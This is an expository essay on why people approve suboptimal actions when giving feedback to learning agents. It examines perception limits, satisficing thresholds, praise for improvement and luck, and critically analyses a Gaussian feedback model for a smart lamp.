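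Other light in the room makes neighbouring levels harder to tell apart. Suppose the bulb gives 500 lux on the desk at full brightness. Turning it down from 66% to 55% takes the desk from 330 lux to 275, a fall of 17%. If a window adds 200 lux, the same dimming takes the desk from 530 lux to 475, a fall of 10%. A user might therefore notice the change in the evening but miss it in the afternoon.

If a user can't tell 55% brightness from 66% even after reading under each, approving 55% may be as harmless as it is for a user who is indifferent. The approval is a mistake only if the difference matters in some way the user doesn't perceive when pressing the button. It might, for example, tire the eyes over an hour. Limits of perception therefore explain harmful mistakes only when the effects of a difference are larger than the sensation it produces or appear later.

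People don't have to press "good" when their perception is imprecise, either. He and colleagues intended "no feedback" partly for moments of confusion, but users can only use it that way if they know they are unsure. Knill and Pouget discuss the hypothesis that the brain represents what it senses as a range of possibilities, each with a probability. In *Probabilistic brains*, Pouget, Beck and colleagues (2013) describe the behavioural and physiological evidence for such representations as strong, although researchers had applied the theories only to very simple tasks. People may therefore have some sense of how reliable their impressions are.

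### Imprecise senses and missing information

A person can also misjudge an option because the relevant information hasn't reached them. Better senses wouldn't help in that case.

Wyon and colleagues (1971), whose work Newsham and colleagues review, changed a room's temperature by half a degree Celsius per minute and let eight participants reverse the change when they felt too hot or too cold. The median swing that went undetected was 5.6°C while they rested and 9.2°C while they did calculations. These figures probably overstate the limits of detection, since people may notice warmth before they feel too hot. Wyon and colleagues suggested that rapid changes escape notice because the skin warms and cools more slowly than the air.

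When temperature changes more slowly, the skin has more time to adjust. Griffiths and McIntyre (1974) changed the temperature by as little as half a degree per hour, and their 32 participants still detected it. With light, by contrast, slow changes seem harder to notice.

The skin's delay in sensing temperature changes would cause a systematic error in a thermostat that learned from approval. If the thermostat raised the temperature and the user responded at once, the air would still feel cooler than it was, so the user would tend to approve settings that later proved too warm. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct this, but waiting a few minutes before asking might.

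Missing information matters even more when people judge how an agent behaves. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) analysed the answers of 280 people who trained an agent in a simple computer game, where it moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Blue balls added 4 points and green balls added 2. Red balls subtracted 2 points, stepping in lava subtracted 3, and each step subtracted 0.1. The participants learned these values and took a short quiz on the rules, so they didn't need to rely on hidden preferences of their own.

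In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections. Most participants saw the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them play on the board where they had just given feedback, and another on a board where the two policies' scores differed as much as possible. The researchers determined which policy was really better by averaging the scores over 18 boards.

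When the new policy was worse on average, participants chose correctly 72.7% of the time if they saw the board with the largest difference, but 42.0% of the time if they saw the board they had given feedback on. Random error alone would leave them at 50% or above, so something was pushing them towards the wrong answer.

Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a habit of assuming that feedback helps, which persisted even though they had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse. The choice of board may have contributed. In a comparison group that accepted every update automatically, 74% of updates improved play on the feedback board, but only 65% improved it on average. A participant could therefore judge correctly that an update improved play on the board they had corrected, and still keep a policy that was no better, or was worse, across the full set.

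The participants were good at judging what they saw. When an update improved play on the feedback board, those who watched that board recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time. They had difficulty because they could infer too little about the other boards from that one.

In He and colleagues' poker example, a trainer also lacks information because of luck, but can get it by watching more hands. In the grid game, watching the same board again would not help, because the trainer would still not have seen the other boards.

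The kind of limit therefore affects whether errors shrink as the gap grows. Imprecise senses produce gap-dependent noise, and so does luck, because a much better play usually shows its advantage within fewer hands. Errors need not shrink when the trainer watches an unrepresentative board, because the trainer could approve an update that helps on that board but makes the agent far worse on every other one.

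## Why an action short of the best is still called good

A user who can't tell 55% brightness from 66% will treat the two levels alike, but might press "bad" at both. Someone whose bulb is too weak for fine sewing might press "bad" at every level, including the best. The first three steps of He and colleagues' argument explain why people make mistakes when ranking options. But when people press "good", they judge one option against a standard, and He and colleagues don't say where people set it.

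### The missing premise

The argument needs an *acceptance threshold*, the level of quality above which a person calls an option good, whether or not they know of a better one. Suppose the threshold lies *d* below the utility of the user's favourite, and the lamp chooses a level whose utility lies *g* below the favourite's. The user's impression of that level has a normal error with standard deviation *s*, which can come from misread tastes, imprecise eyesight or a wavering standard. The user approves if the impression exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability

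Φ((*d* − *g*) / *s*).

The table gives the rate of approval for three users when *s* is 0.1.

| Gap from the favourite | Threshold equal to the favourite | Threshold 0.1 below it | Threshold 0.2 below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the favourite itself) | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.4 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |

The three users are equally imprecise and differ only in how demanding they are. The most demanding user seldom approves a level 0.1 short of the best, but also rejects the best level itself half the time. The least demanding user approves the level 0.1 short of the best 84% of the time. Imprecision alone doesn't make people readily approve near-optimal actions. They also have to be willing to accept less than the best.

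Even with precise perception, a user can approve actions short of the best. If *s* is almost zero, the user whose threshold is 0.2 below the favourite approves every level within 0.2 of it and no others. The threshold determines how wide a range of levels the user approves, and errors of perception only make approval less predictable near the edges of that range.

He and colleagues could reply that users have a particular level in mind and press "good" when the light looks the same. This is a reasonable account of how people might use a lamp, and it makes imprecise eyesight matter again. But users would still be applying a threshold for how much difference to accept, set at the limit of what they can see. If the reply is right, people will reject a level once they can tell it from their favourite.

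If people also approve levels that they can easily tell from their favourite, it is misleading to call this noise. A user who calls 55% good because it is good enough is answering correctly, but the learner will misinterpret the answer if it takes "good" to mean "best". Asking again doesn't help, because the user gives the same answer. For example, with an *s* of 0.02 and a threshold 0.2 below the favourite, the user approves both the favourite and a level 0.05 short of it practically every time.

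### Satisficing

In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that people often simplify decisions by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level. Choosing an option because it reaches that level, without looking for the best one, became known as *satisficing*.

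One objection is that the seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon answers that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. He also says that sorting prices into only satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a good approximation if extra money matters much less above a certain price.

Both answers apply to the lamp to some extent. The user sees one level at a time and often has to judge it without knowing the others. The difference between a utility of 0.97 and one of 1 may also be too small to care about. But unlike a seller, who gives up all later offers by accepting one, a user who approves 55% can still see 66% and approve that too. Only the risk that the lamp will stop trying other levels gives the user a reason to settle early.

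Satisficing also saves effort, though far less when choosing among a lamp's ten levels than in a complicated decision such as a chess move. Simon estimated that a chess player looking sixteen moves ahead, eight by each side, might face about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for moves that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions.

Simon based his proposal on casual observation and explicitly didn't claim that people always simplify this way. His paper explains why a sensible person might call a second-best option good, but experiments would have to show whether lamp users do so.

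### Visible changes that people accept

Research on dimming office lights provides a fairly direct test, because some experimenters asked people both whether they noticed a change and whether they would accept it. People generally notice when the light falls by about 20% to 30%, or by somewhat less in some experiments. Elliott and Hu report that Akashi and Neches (2005) found that 80% of people would accept a 30% reduction when working on paper and a 40% reduction when working at a computer. When people knew that dimming would save energy, these reductions rose to 40% and 50%.

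The Lighting Research Center's *Reducing Barriers to Use of High Efficiency Lighting Systems* (2003) includes a draft report by Akashi and Neches on what appears to be the same experiment. Twenty people did word puzzles in a windowless private office lit to 500 lux. The light then changed over ten seconds to one of thirteen levels between 20 and 1,000 lux, including the original 500. The experimenter then asked whether the person had noticed a change and, if so, whether it was acceptable.

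Each person did this in two sessions on different days. Before one session, they read instructions to imagine working for a firm in a region close to a power shortage. They also read that dimming would cut the firm's bill, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make new power plants near their homes less likely. Half the participants had this session first.

People noticed reductions of more than about 15% in both sessions, so the page didn't affect what they detected, but it considerably increased the reductions they accepted. Without the page, 80% of participants accepted a drop of 190 lux, or 38%, and with it 80% accepted a drop of 270 lux, or 54%. Half of the participants accepted a drop of 60% without the page and 76% with it. If people had rejected every change they could see, the page shouldn't have affected their answers.

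Newsham and colleagues report a much lower figure for uninformed people in their review of work by Akashi, Neches and Bierman, apparently from the same series of experiments.

| Account | Reduction accepted by 80% without the energy information | Reduction accepted by 80% with it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report, all tasks | 38% | 54% |
| Newsham and colleagues, all tasks | 20% | 54% |
| Elliott and Hu, paper tasks | 30% | 40% |
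| Elliott and Hu, computer tasks | 40% | 50% |

A figure of 20% would mean that uninformed people accepted little more dimming than they failed to notice, as we would expect if imprecise eyesight were the main cause. The other accounts put it at 30% or more, so the lower figure is probably an outlier, but the evidence is firmer for informed people. The information may have changed people's utilities rather than their thresholds, since dim light is worth more to someone who cares about power plants. In either case, informed people accepted light they could see was dimmer.

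Temperature experiments show a similar pattern. Newsham and colleagues describe one in which 36 people sat in a room that became warmer or cooler over four hours. They accepted a change of 2°C at 0.5°C per hour, a rate people can detect, and a change of 6°C at 1.5°C per hour. In another experiment, the temperature rose from 23°C at 0.6°C per hour, and more than 80% of 24 people accepted it until it reached about 27°C.

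These results suggest that people approve lamp levels well outside the range that imprecise eyesight can explain. If a user's favourite level is 66%, a level of 44% gives a third less light. With a just noticeable difference of 20%, the earlier model of comparison predicts that users would correctly pick the brighter of these two levels about 93% of the time. Yet a reduction of a third is within or close to what most people in Akashi and Neches's experiment accepted.

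However, they hadn't chosen the 500 lux they started from. Some may have preferred less light, in which case the dimming was an improvement. Experiments in which people set the light themselves avoid this problem. In one that Newsham and colleagues review, 20 people did their own work for two days and chose their preferred level each morning. After 15 minutes, the light began to dim by 8% every three minutes. On average, people let it fall by about 30% before they intervened when the lamps could reach 830 lux, 40% when they could reach 1,660 lux, and 60% when they could reach 3,100 lux.

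These people had just worked under the level they liked best and still accepted much less light. But the dimming was slow enough that they may have missed part of it, and adjusting a light takes more effort than answering a question. In a similar experiment by Newsham and other colleagues, the light fell by between 13% and 80% before each of the ten participants adjusted it. If a lamp's users vary this much, one threshold won't describe them all.

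"Acceptable" is also a weaker word than "good", and people may accept a dim light for ten seconds that they wouldn't want for an afternoon. Research by the Lighting Research Center partly addresses the concern about duration. It found that occupants accepted a reduction of one third for up to two hours, which is partly why the center chose that reduction for a later field test in New York City.

The concern about wording is harder to dismiss. When people in the Copenhagen experiment judged their own settings, which averaged 337 lux, more than half of the answers were requests for more light. Among Akashi and Neches's uninformed participants, acceptance was 80% when the light was reduced to 310 lux. The rooms and people differed between the studies, but so did the question. Asking people whether they would prefer more or less light invites them to compare the current light with something better.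 The lamp's "good" button falls somewhere between that question and asking whether the light is acceptable, and users may interpret it differently.

### Praise for improvement

Trainers may also approve a suboptimal action because they are responding to something other than its quality. Researchers who model feedback usually assume that people are noisy but unbiased. They often use the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an answer rises exponentially with its utility. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that feedback varies with the person and the setting and changes as the interaction goes on. Their paper calls for research rather than reporting experiments, but there is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour.

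MacGlashan and colleagues asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told the trainers that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

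The dog made three runs, and the trainer rated every step with a slider from −50 to 50. The ratings did not affect the dog's behaviour, which the researchers had programmed in advance. In the first two runs, the behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the trainer's group. In the third, it was alright for every group. The table gives the ratings for the third run's first step, which was the same in every group.

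| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean mark | Median mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Trainers tended to praise the long route when it followed bad behaviour and to punish it otherwise. Feedback in the "bad" group differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. A fixed acceptance threshold can't explain this, because the long route would be either above the threshold in all three groups or below it in all three.

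MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage function*,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then behaves as usual, and *V* is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is positive if the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour. If trainers base their feedback on the advantage, they praise a second-best action while the agent usually does something worse, then punish the same action once the agent has learned the best one.

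The lamp's choices don't affect later states, so the advantage of a light level is its utility minus the average utility of the levels the lamp usually chooses. Suppose that for a reader, 22% has a utility of 0.5, 55% has 0.97 and 66% has 1. If the lamp nearly always chooses 22%, the advantage of 55% is 0.47. Once the lamp nearly always chooses 66%, the advantage of 55% falls to −0.03, even though the reader's tastes and eyesight haven't changed.

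People may also give such praise to actions far from optimal. If the lamp usually leaves the reader in the dark, even setting it to 22% has a large advantage. Early in training, approvals could therefore be scattered over many mediocre levels instead of clustering around the favourite.

The advantage function doesn't fit all of the results. After two alright runs, a third alright run is neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet the trainers who saw this sequence gave the lowest mean mark of all. They may have been impatient with a dog that kept making the same mistake, or they may have had a fixed standard that the long route failed to meet and relaxed it only for a dog that was improving. An experiment with several routes of different lengths could help separate these explanations.

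### Encouragement and messages

Trainers may also be lenient to keep the learner motivated. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot to bake a cake. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive.

Most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie behaved correctly. This counts against the researchers' first suspicion, that the rewards were mostly positive because she was getting better. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several participants said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have stopped punishing her because she showed no immediate reaction to it.

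The high share of positive rewards doesn't prove that people praised bad actions. If a trainer praised every correct step and stayed silent about the wrong ones, 100% of their rewards would be positive. Loftin and colleagues found that many trainers tend to stay silent about wrong steps. To measure leniency, one would need to know how often people praised wrong steps.

Thomaz and colleagues also found that people used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Trainers could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf. This made no sense as feedback on what Sophie had done, so they were apparently telling her to pick it up. The learning algorithm had no way to use a reward as advice about the future, so it credited the reward to what had already happened.

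Advice of this kind can lead people to approve any action, however poor, that comes just before a good one. Participants had already been told that they were giving feedback and couldn't tell Sophie what to do, so a clearer explanation might not prevent such advice. The lamp's users are less likely to give it because they don't know which level will come next.

A teacher may even have good reason to reward a move in the wrong direction. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed a task to study this in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*. A virtual dog stands on the last of four tiles in a row, next to the door of its home. The teacher wants the dog to learn to walk towards the door from every tile. But each time the dog goes in, it returns to the last tile, so it never visits the others. The teacher first has to drive it away from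 home, by punishing steps towards the door or rewarding steps away from it, and then teach it to walk towards the door.

The best possible teacher needs about 11 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues found that 791 people recruited online fell short of this but could still teach the task fairly efficiently if the dog learned quickly from each reward and gave little weight to future ones. Some may have relied on punishment alone, so the group's success doesn't show how many people praised a wrong step. The task also required an unusual strategy, which people may rarely need with a lamp. Still, a user who wanted to try brighter settings could press "good" at 77% to make the lamp slightly brighter, without liking 77% much.

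### Equally good actions, luck and slips

Sometimes the trainer has no single favourite strategy. Cederborg and colleagues found in 2015 that an agent learned a version of Pac-Man better from people than from a simulated teacher, which was unexpected because the simulated teacher had computed an optimal policy. People may have taught better because they approved any strategy that looked optimal, while the simulated teacher approved only its own policy. Many of the people's approvals would count as errors by the simulated teacher's standard.

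Sahni, Harrison and colleagues followed this up in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016) by having ten graduate students mark an agent's moves in two small grid worlds. In one, two routes to the goal looked identical, and nobody preferred either. In the other, one route ran beside pits. Six students said they preferred the safer route, mostly because the agent was less likely to fall in, and four had no preference.

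The pits show that actions can be equally good by the designer's measure but not by the trainer's. An agent that follows either route perfectly does equally well, but one that is still learning may make mistakes. Sahni and colleagues asked the students about their preferences in interviews afterwards, so the result shows what the students thought they were doing rather than which moves they approved. Some students who reported no preference may also have had one too weak to mention.

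When trainers judge by results, luck can lead them to approve a worse action, as in the poker example from He and colleagues. If the best play wins 60% of the time and a worse one wins 40%, a trainer who approves every win will approve the worse play 40% of the time.

Finally, people sometimes press the wrong button or press it too late. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and the feedback on it. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make 6 to 24 more decisions before a press arrived. They reduced the problem by applying each press to an earlier decision. A lamp that waits for an answer doesn't need this correction, though its user can still press the wrong button.

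### What would tell the causes apart

These causes lead to different predictions about a trainer who has approved a suboptimal action. The table shows how approval would change under each cause in four situations.

| Why the trainer approved | The gap grows | The agent repeats the action | The agent's earlier behaviour was better | The trainer has just seen the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
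| Couldn't tell it from the favourite | Falls once the difference is noticeable | Varies near the limit of perception | No change | Falls, because memory is fresh |
| Found it good enough | Falls at the threshold, perhaps long after the difference is noticeable | Varies only near the threshold | No change if the threshold is fixed | Little change, unless the threshold rises |
| Saw improvement | Lasts while the action beats the agent's habit | Fades as the action becomes the habit | Can turn into disapproval | Little change until the agent adopts the best action |
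| Wanted to encourage the agent | Falls slowly, if at all | Little change | May fall if the agent seems to need less help | Little change |
| Was pointing to the next step | No change | Depends on what comes next | Little change | Little change |
| Was teaching in stages | May not fall | Stops when the agent has learned that stage | Depends on what it still has to learn | Little change |
| Liked several actions equally | Begins to fall when a gap appears | Same answer | No change | No change |
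| Saw a lucky result | Falls as success becomes rarer | Depends on the result | Little change | Little change |
| Slipped | No change | Rare, random errors | No change | No change |

Imprecise perception could explain why people approve an action less often the further it falls short of the best one, but a threshold for approval, luck or a wish to reward improvement can produce the same trend. To separate imprecise perception from a threshold, an experimenter has to measure both what people can detect and what the same people approve. Akashi and Neches did this, so their study is the most useful evidence for a threshold, despite its small sample and the conflicting reports of one figure.

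MacGlashan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the effect of the agent's history, because they changed the dog's earlier behaviour but kept the step the same. The trainers in the "bad" group had also seen the best route beforehand, which is relevant to the last column of the table.

The Copenhagen lighting experiment also showed that people were less satisfied with the same light after using a brighter dial. They had no learner to encourage or reward for progress, so their standard itself must have shifted. Some apparent praise for improvement could come from the same kind of shift. For example, a trainer who has just watched a dog trample the green squares may sincerely find the long route good.

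People in these experiments weren't asked to approve or disapprove of the same suboptimal action repeatedly under unchanged conditions, so the results can't show how much of the variation in their responses is random. The rewards in Sophie's kitchen are even harder to interpret, because encouragement, silence about errors and advice about the next step could all have raised the share of positive rewards.

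He and colleagues' lamp rules out some of the causes, because its light levels don't depend on luck and users can't see which level is coming next. Users could also read the current level on their screens, so someone who knew that they preferred 66% could recognise 55% by its number even if the two looked the same. If they still approved 55%, poor eyesight would be an unlikely reason. Asking users which of the two levels is better would help to separate the remaining causes. A user who approves both but consistently chooses 66% has a threshold below 55%, while one whose choices are close to random either can't tell the levels apart or doesn't care.

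## A feedback model in which approval declines with distance

If people approve an action less often the further it falls short of the best one, a learning algorithm can use this decline whatever its cause, as long as it has a formula for the probability of each answer. For this purpose, He and colleagues proposed a formula and an algorithm that estimates the user's favourite actions and how quickly approval declines with distance from them.

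### The probability of each answer

Number the lamp's levels from 0 for darkness to 9 for 99% brightness. If a reader's favourite is 66%, its number is 6, and 55% lies one step away. In the model, the user's three possible answers have these probabilities:

good: *p*₊ = μ₊ · *e*

bad: *p*₋ = μ₋ · [1 − (1 − ε) · *e*]

no feedback: *p*₀ = 1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋

where

*e* = exp(−(*a* − λ(*s*))² / (2σ²)).

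Here *a* is the number of the level the lamp has chosen, and λ(*s*) is the number of the user's favourite in state *s*. The factor *e* follows a bell-shaped Gaussian curve that is 1 at the favourite and falls towards 0 on both sides. The tolerance width σ sets how slowly it falls. At a distance of σ steps *e* is 0.61, and at 2σ steps it is 0.14.

The other symbols describe how readily the user answers. The user presses "good" at the favourite with probability μ₊, and the probability of pressing "bad" approaches μ₋ at levels far from it. He and colleagues set the constant ε to 0.01, which leaves a small chance of pressing "bad" even at the favourite. They limit μ₊ to 1 − ε so that the probabilities of "good" and "bad" never add up to more than 1.

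The table shows the three probabilities for a user with μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.8.

| Tolerance width σ | Steps from the favourite | Good | Bad | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.008 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.546 | 0.320 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.122 | 0.693 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.008 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.851 | 0.051 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.721 | 0.166 | 0.114 |

With σ = 1, the user approves the level next to their favourite a little more than half the time. With σ = 3, they approve it almost as often as they approve the favourite.

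This user is slightly more likely to stay silent at poor levels. Someone who complains readily but seldom praises would stay silent more often at good levels. If μ₊ is 0.2, μ₋ is 0.9 and σ is 1, the chance of silence is 79% at the favourite and 19% two steps away. The meaning of silence therefore depends on the trainer, a strength the model keeps from the older one by Loftin and colleagues. Loftin and colleagues use μ for the probability of withholding feedback, whereas He and colleagues use it for the probability of giving feedback.

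The formula for silence doesn't quite match its intended use, however. He and colleagues suggest that users might press "no feedback" when they are confused or when a level is neither good nor bad. Both seem most likely at middling distances. But the probability of silence works out as

*p*₀ = 1 − μ₋ − [μ₊ − (1 − ε)μ₋] · *e*,

and only *e* depends on distance. Silence can therefore become steadily more likely with distance or steadily less likely, but it can't peak in between.

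### How the algorithm updates its estimates

He and colleagues call their algorithm Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback, or ABLUF. It works as follows.

1. The lamp observes the state and switches to the level that the program currently estimates to be the favourite. The first estimate is random.
2. The user answers, and the program adds the state, level and answer to its history.
3. Holding σ fixed, the program estimates the favourite in each state again, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing.
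4. Holding the favourites fixed, it adjusts σ.
5. It returns to the first step until the user is satisfied.

The lamp never tries a level just to gather information, so it moves on only when an answer changes the program's estimate.

The program could readily estimate the user's favourites from the user's habits, μ₊ and μ₋, or the habits from the favourites, but it is given neither. *Expectation-maximization* is a standard method for problems like this. The program starts with a guess at the favourites and works out how plausible each combination of habits is given that guess. It then picks the favourites that best explain the answers, averaged over those combinations, and repeats both steps with the new favourites.

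Ideally, the program would average over σ as well, but He and colleagues call that calculation intractable. The average would cover an infinite range because σ has no upper limit, and a third unknown greatly increases the work. If the program tried 100 values of each unknown, it would have to evaluate 10,000 combinations of μ₊ and μ₋, but a million once it included σ.

For a lamp with ten levels, both obstacles look surmountable. If σ were 30, the user would approve a level nine steps from the favourite 96% as often as the favourite itself, so a program could ignore larger values and lose very little. A modern computer can also handle a million combinations, although repeating the calculation after every answer might cause a delay. He and colleagues chose a faster shortcut, but it uses a single value of σ at a time and so ignores how uncertain that value is.

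With σ fixed, the new favourite in state *s* is the action *a* that maximizes

∫₀¹ ∫₀^(1−ε) *P*(*h* | μ₊, μ₋, λ) · ln *P*(*h*ₛ | μ₊, μ₋, *a*) dμ₊ dμ₋,

where λ stands for the previous estimates of the favourites, *h* is the whole history and *h*ₛ is the part of it from state *s*. The first factor is the probability of the whole history if the user had these habits, so it gives more weight to plausible habits. The second is the logarithm of the probability of the answers in state *s* if *a* were the favourite there. Because the weights come from the whole history, answers about reading light help the program interpret silence while the user watches videos.

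The published derivation contains a small inconsistency. He and colleagues assume that all combinations of μ₊ and μ₋ are equally likely beforehand and give the density of this uniform distribution as 2, but their limits of integration describe a rectangle with an area of 0.99, which requires a density of about 1.01. A density of 2 would fit a triangle in which μ₊ and μ₋ add up to at most 1, and one sentence in the paper sets the upper limit of μ₊ at 1 − μ₋.

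The constant doesn't change the comparison between actions because it affects every action's score in the same way. The choice between the rectangle and the triangle would matter more, because the triangle excludes anyone who nearly always answers, such as the user in the table above, whose two values add up to 1.7.

To adjust σ, the program compares the model with the user's record. The model's approval rates depend on μ₊, which the program has averaged over without estimating, so He and colleagues divide one rate by another to cancel it. The model's rate is μ₊ at the estimated favourite and μ₊ · e^(−1/(2σ²)) at a neighbouring level, so the ratio is e^(−1/(2σ²)). If a user has approved the favourite 90% of the time and the neighbouring level 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.92.

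They do the same for disapproval, dividing by the rate at the level furthest from the favourite. This ratio is only approximate, because even the furthest level may be too close to the favourite for disapproval to reach its maximum rate, μ₋. If σ is 3 and the favourite is 66%, the user disapproves of darkness, six steps away, at only 87% of μ₋.

The program then uses gradient descent, a method that changes a number in small steps to reduce an error. The error is the squared difference between the model's ratio and the observed one. For approvals, its slope with respect to σ is

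2 · (*a* − λ(*s*))² / σ³ · (*e* − *r*) · *e*,

where *r* is the observed ratio. If the model predicts more approval than the user has given, the slope is positive and the program lowers σ. The program multiplies the slope by 0.4σ³, which cancels the σ³ in the denominator, and averages the result over every combination of state and level.

These steps can be very small because they are averaged over 30 combinations of three states and ten levels. If σ starts at 3, the approvals of the neighbouring level in the example lower it by only about 0.01 per round. A level four steps away that the user never approves lowers it by 0.07. The observed rates are also crude early in training. A level that the lamp has tried once has an approval rate of either 0 or 1, and an untried level has no rate.

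The printed slope for disapprovals appears to contain an error. By the chain rule, it should end in the factor *e*, as the slope for approvals does, but He and colleagues print the model's disapproval ratio there instead. Both factors are positive, so each level still moves σ in the right direction. But if the program follows the printed formula, distant levels change σ too much. With σ = 1, the printed factor two steps from the favourite is 0.87, while the correct factor is 0.14.

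### How much an approval counts

Suppose the lamp shines at 55% and the user presses "good". The strength of this evidence for 55% over 66% as the user's favourite is the probability of the approval if 55% is the favourite, divided by its probability if 66% is.

In the all-or-nothing model with an error rate of 0.1, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 if the user always answers, so the odds are 9:1. The odds stay the same if the user is sometimes silent, because Loftin and colleagues' formulas multiply both probabilities by the chance that the user answers. In the distance model, μ₊ also cancels, which leaves odds of 1/*e*.

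The last column of the table assumes that 55% and 66% are the only candidates and were equally likely to begin with.

| Model | Odds after one approval | Odds after five approvals | Probability that 55% is the favourite after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, 10% errors | 9:1 | 59,049:1 | 99.998% |
| Distance, σ = 1 | 1.65:1 | 12.2:1 | 92% |
| Distance, σ = 3 | 1.06:1 | 1.32:1 | 57% |

A higher error rate makes the all-or-nothing model less confident but doesn't close the gap. Loftin and colleagues assumed a 20% error rate in their simulations, which gives odds of 4:1 after one approval and 1,024:1 after five.

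An approval in the distance model is weaker evidence for distinguishing neighbouring levels than in the all-or-nothing model, but stronger evidence against distant ones. In the all-or-nothing model, approval of 55% doesn't affect the odds between 66% and darkness, because 55% would be equally wrong if either were correct. In the distance model, the same approval favours 66% over darkness by about 160,000:1 if σ is 1, and by 3.8:1 if σ is 3.

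If all ten levels are equally likely at first, one approval of the 55% level raises its probability to 50% in the all-or-nothing model and leaves each of the other nine at 5.6%. In the distance model with σ = 1, the 55% level has a probability of 40% after the same approval, and each of its two neighbours has 24%. All the levels more than two steps away have less than 1% in total. The exact level would still be uncertain, but it would probably be close to 55%.

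Disapproval counts for much more than approval in the distance model. If σ is 1, one press of "bad" at 55% counts against 55%, relative to 66%, by 40:1, and it would take eight approvals of 55% to outweigh it. If σ is 3, it would take 34 approvals. In the all-or-nothing model, one approval cancels the press and a second outweighs it.

This imbalance arises because ε makes disapproval of the favourite extremely rare. That may suit a tolerant user who never presses the wrong button, but a demanding user might well reject their favourite occasionally. With σ = 3, one such rejection could keep the lamp from the right level for a long time.

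Mistaken approvals far from the favourite are also a problem for the model. If σ is fixed, the probability of a set of approvals depends on the sum of the squared distances between the approved levels and the supposed favourite. The average of the approved levels minimizes this sum, so the best estimate of the favourite from approvals alone is that average, rounded to the nearest available level.

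Suppose a user approves 66% five times, then accidentally presses "good" when the lamp is off. Averaging the levels, five 6s and a 0, gives 5, so the best estimate drops to 55%. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm avoids this mistake. It scores each level mainly by its own approvals minus its disapprovals, so 66% would still score far higher than any other level.

The Gaussian suits gap-dependent noise, but it barely allows for slips that are equally likely at every distance. He and colleagues could have added a small constant chance of approval at every level, much as ε allows for disapproval of the favourite. An accidental press would then distort learning less, and nearby approvals would still be weak evidence.

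### Other models of approval

Griffith and colleagues also assume a constant error rate. In their approach, which they call policy shaping, the agent weights each action by

*C*^(Δₐ) · (1 − *C*)^(sum of Δ over the other actions),

where *C* is the trainer's consistency and Δₐ is, as before, action *a*'s "right" labels minus its "wrong" ones. One approval of 55% favours it over 66% by *C* / (1 − *C*). This is 9:1 when *C* is 0.9, exactly as in the all-or-nothing model.

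A designer who expects people to approve near-optimal actions could choose a lower *C*, but this would weaken every label equally. At 0.55, the lowest value Griffith and colleagues tested, one approval gives odds of only 1.22:1. Those odds would apply between 55% and 66%, where caution is sensible, and also between 55% and darkness, where the user's answer is probably reliable.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended policy shaping by estimating a separate consistency for each trainer. Suppose a trainer has approved an action eight times and disapproved twice, and the program estimates a 90% probability that the action is optimal. The eight approvals are correct if the action is optimal, and the two disapprovals are correct if it isn't. The new estimate of consistency is the expected share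 of correct feedback, (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10, or 74%. The program repeats the calculation until the estimate settles, then averages the results over states and actions to get one number per trainer.

To test the method, Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers in a small Pac-Man game, with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimated consistencies converged on the true values. A trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent can reverse the labels of a trainer it estimates to be usually wrong. Performance was much worse when the program assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer.

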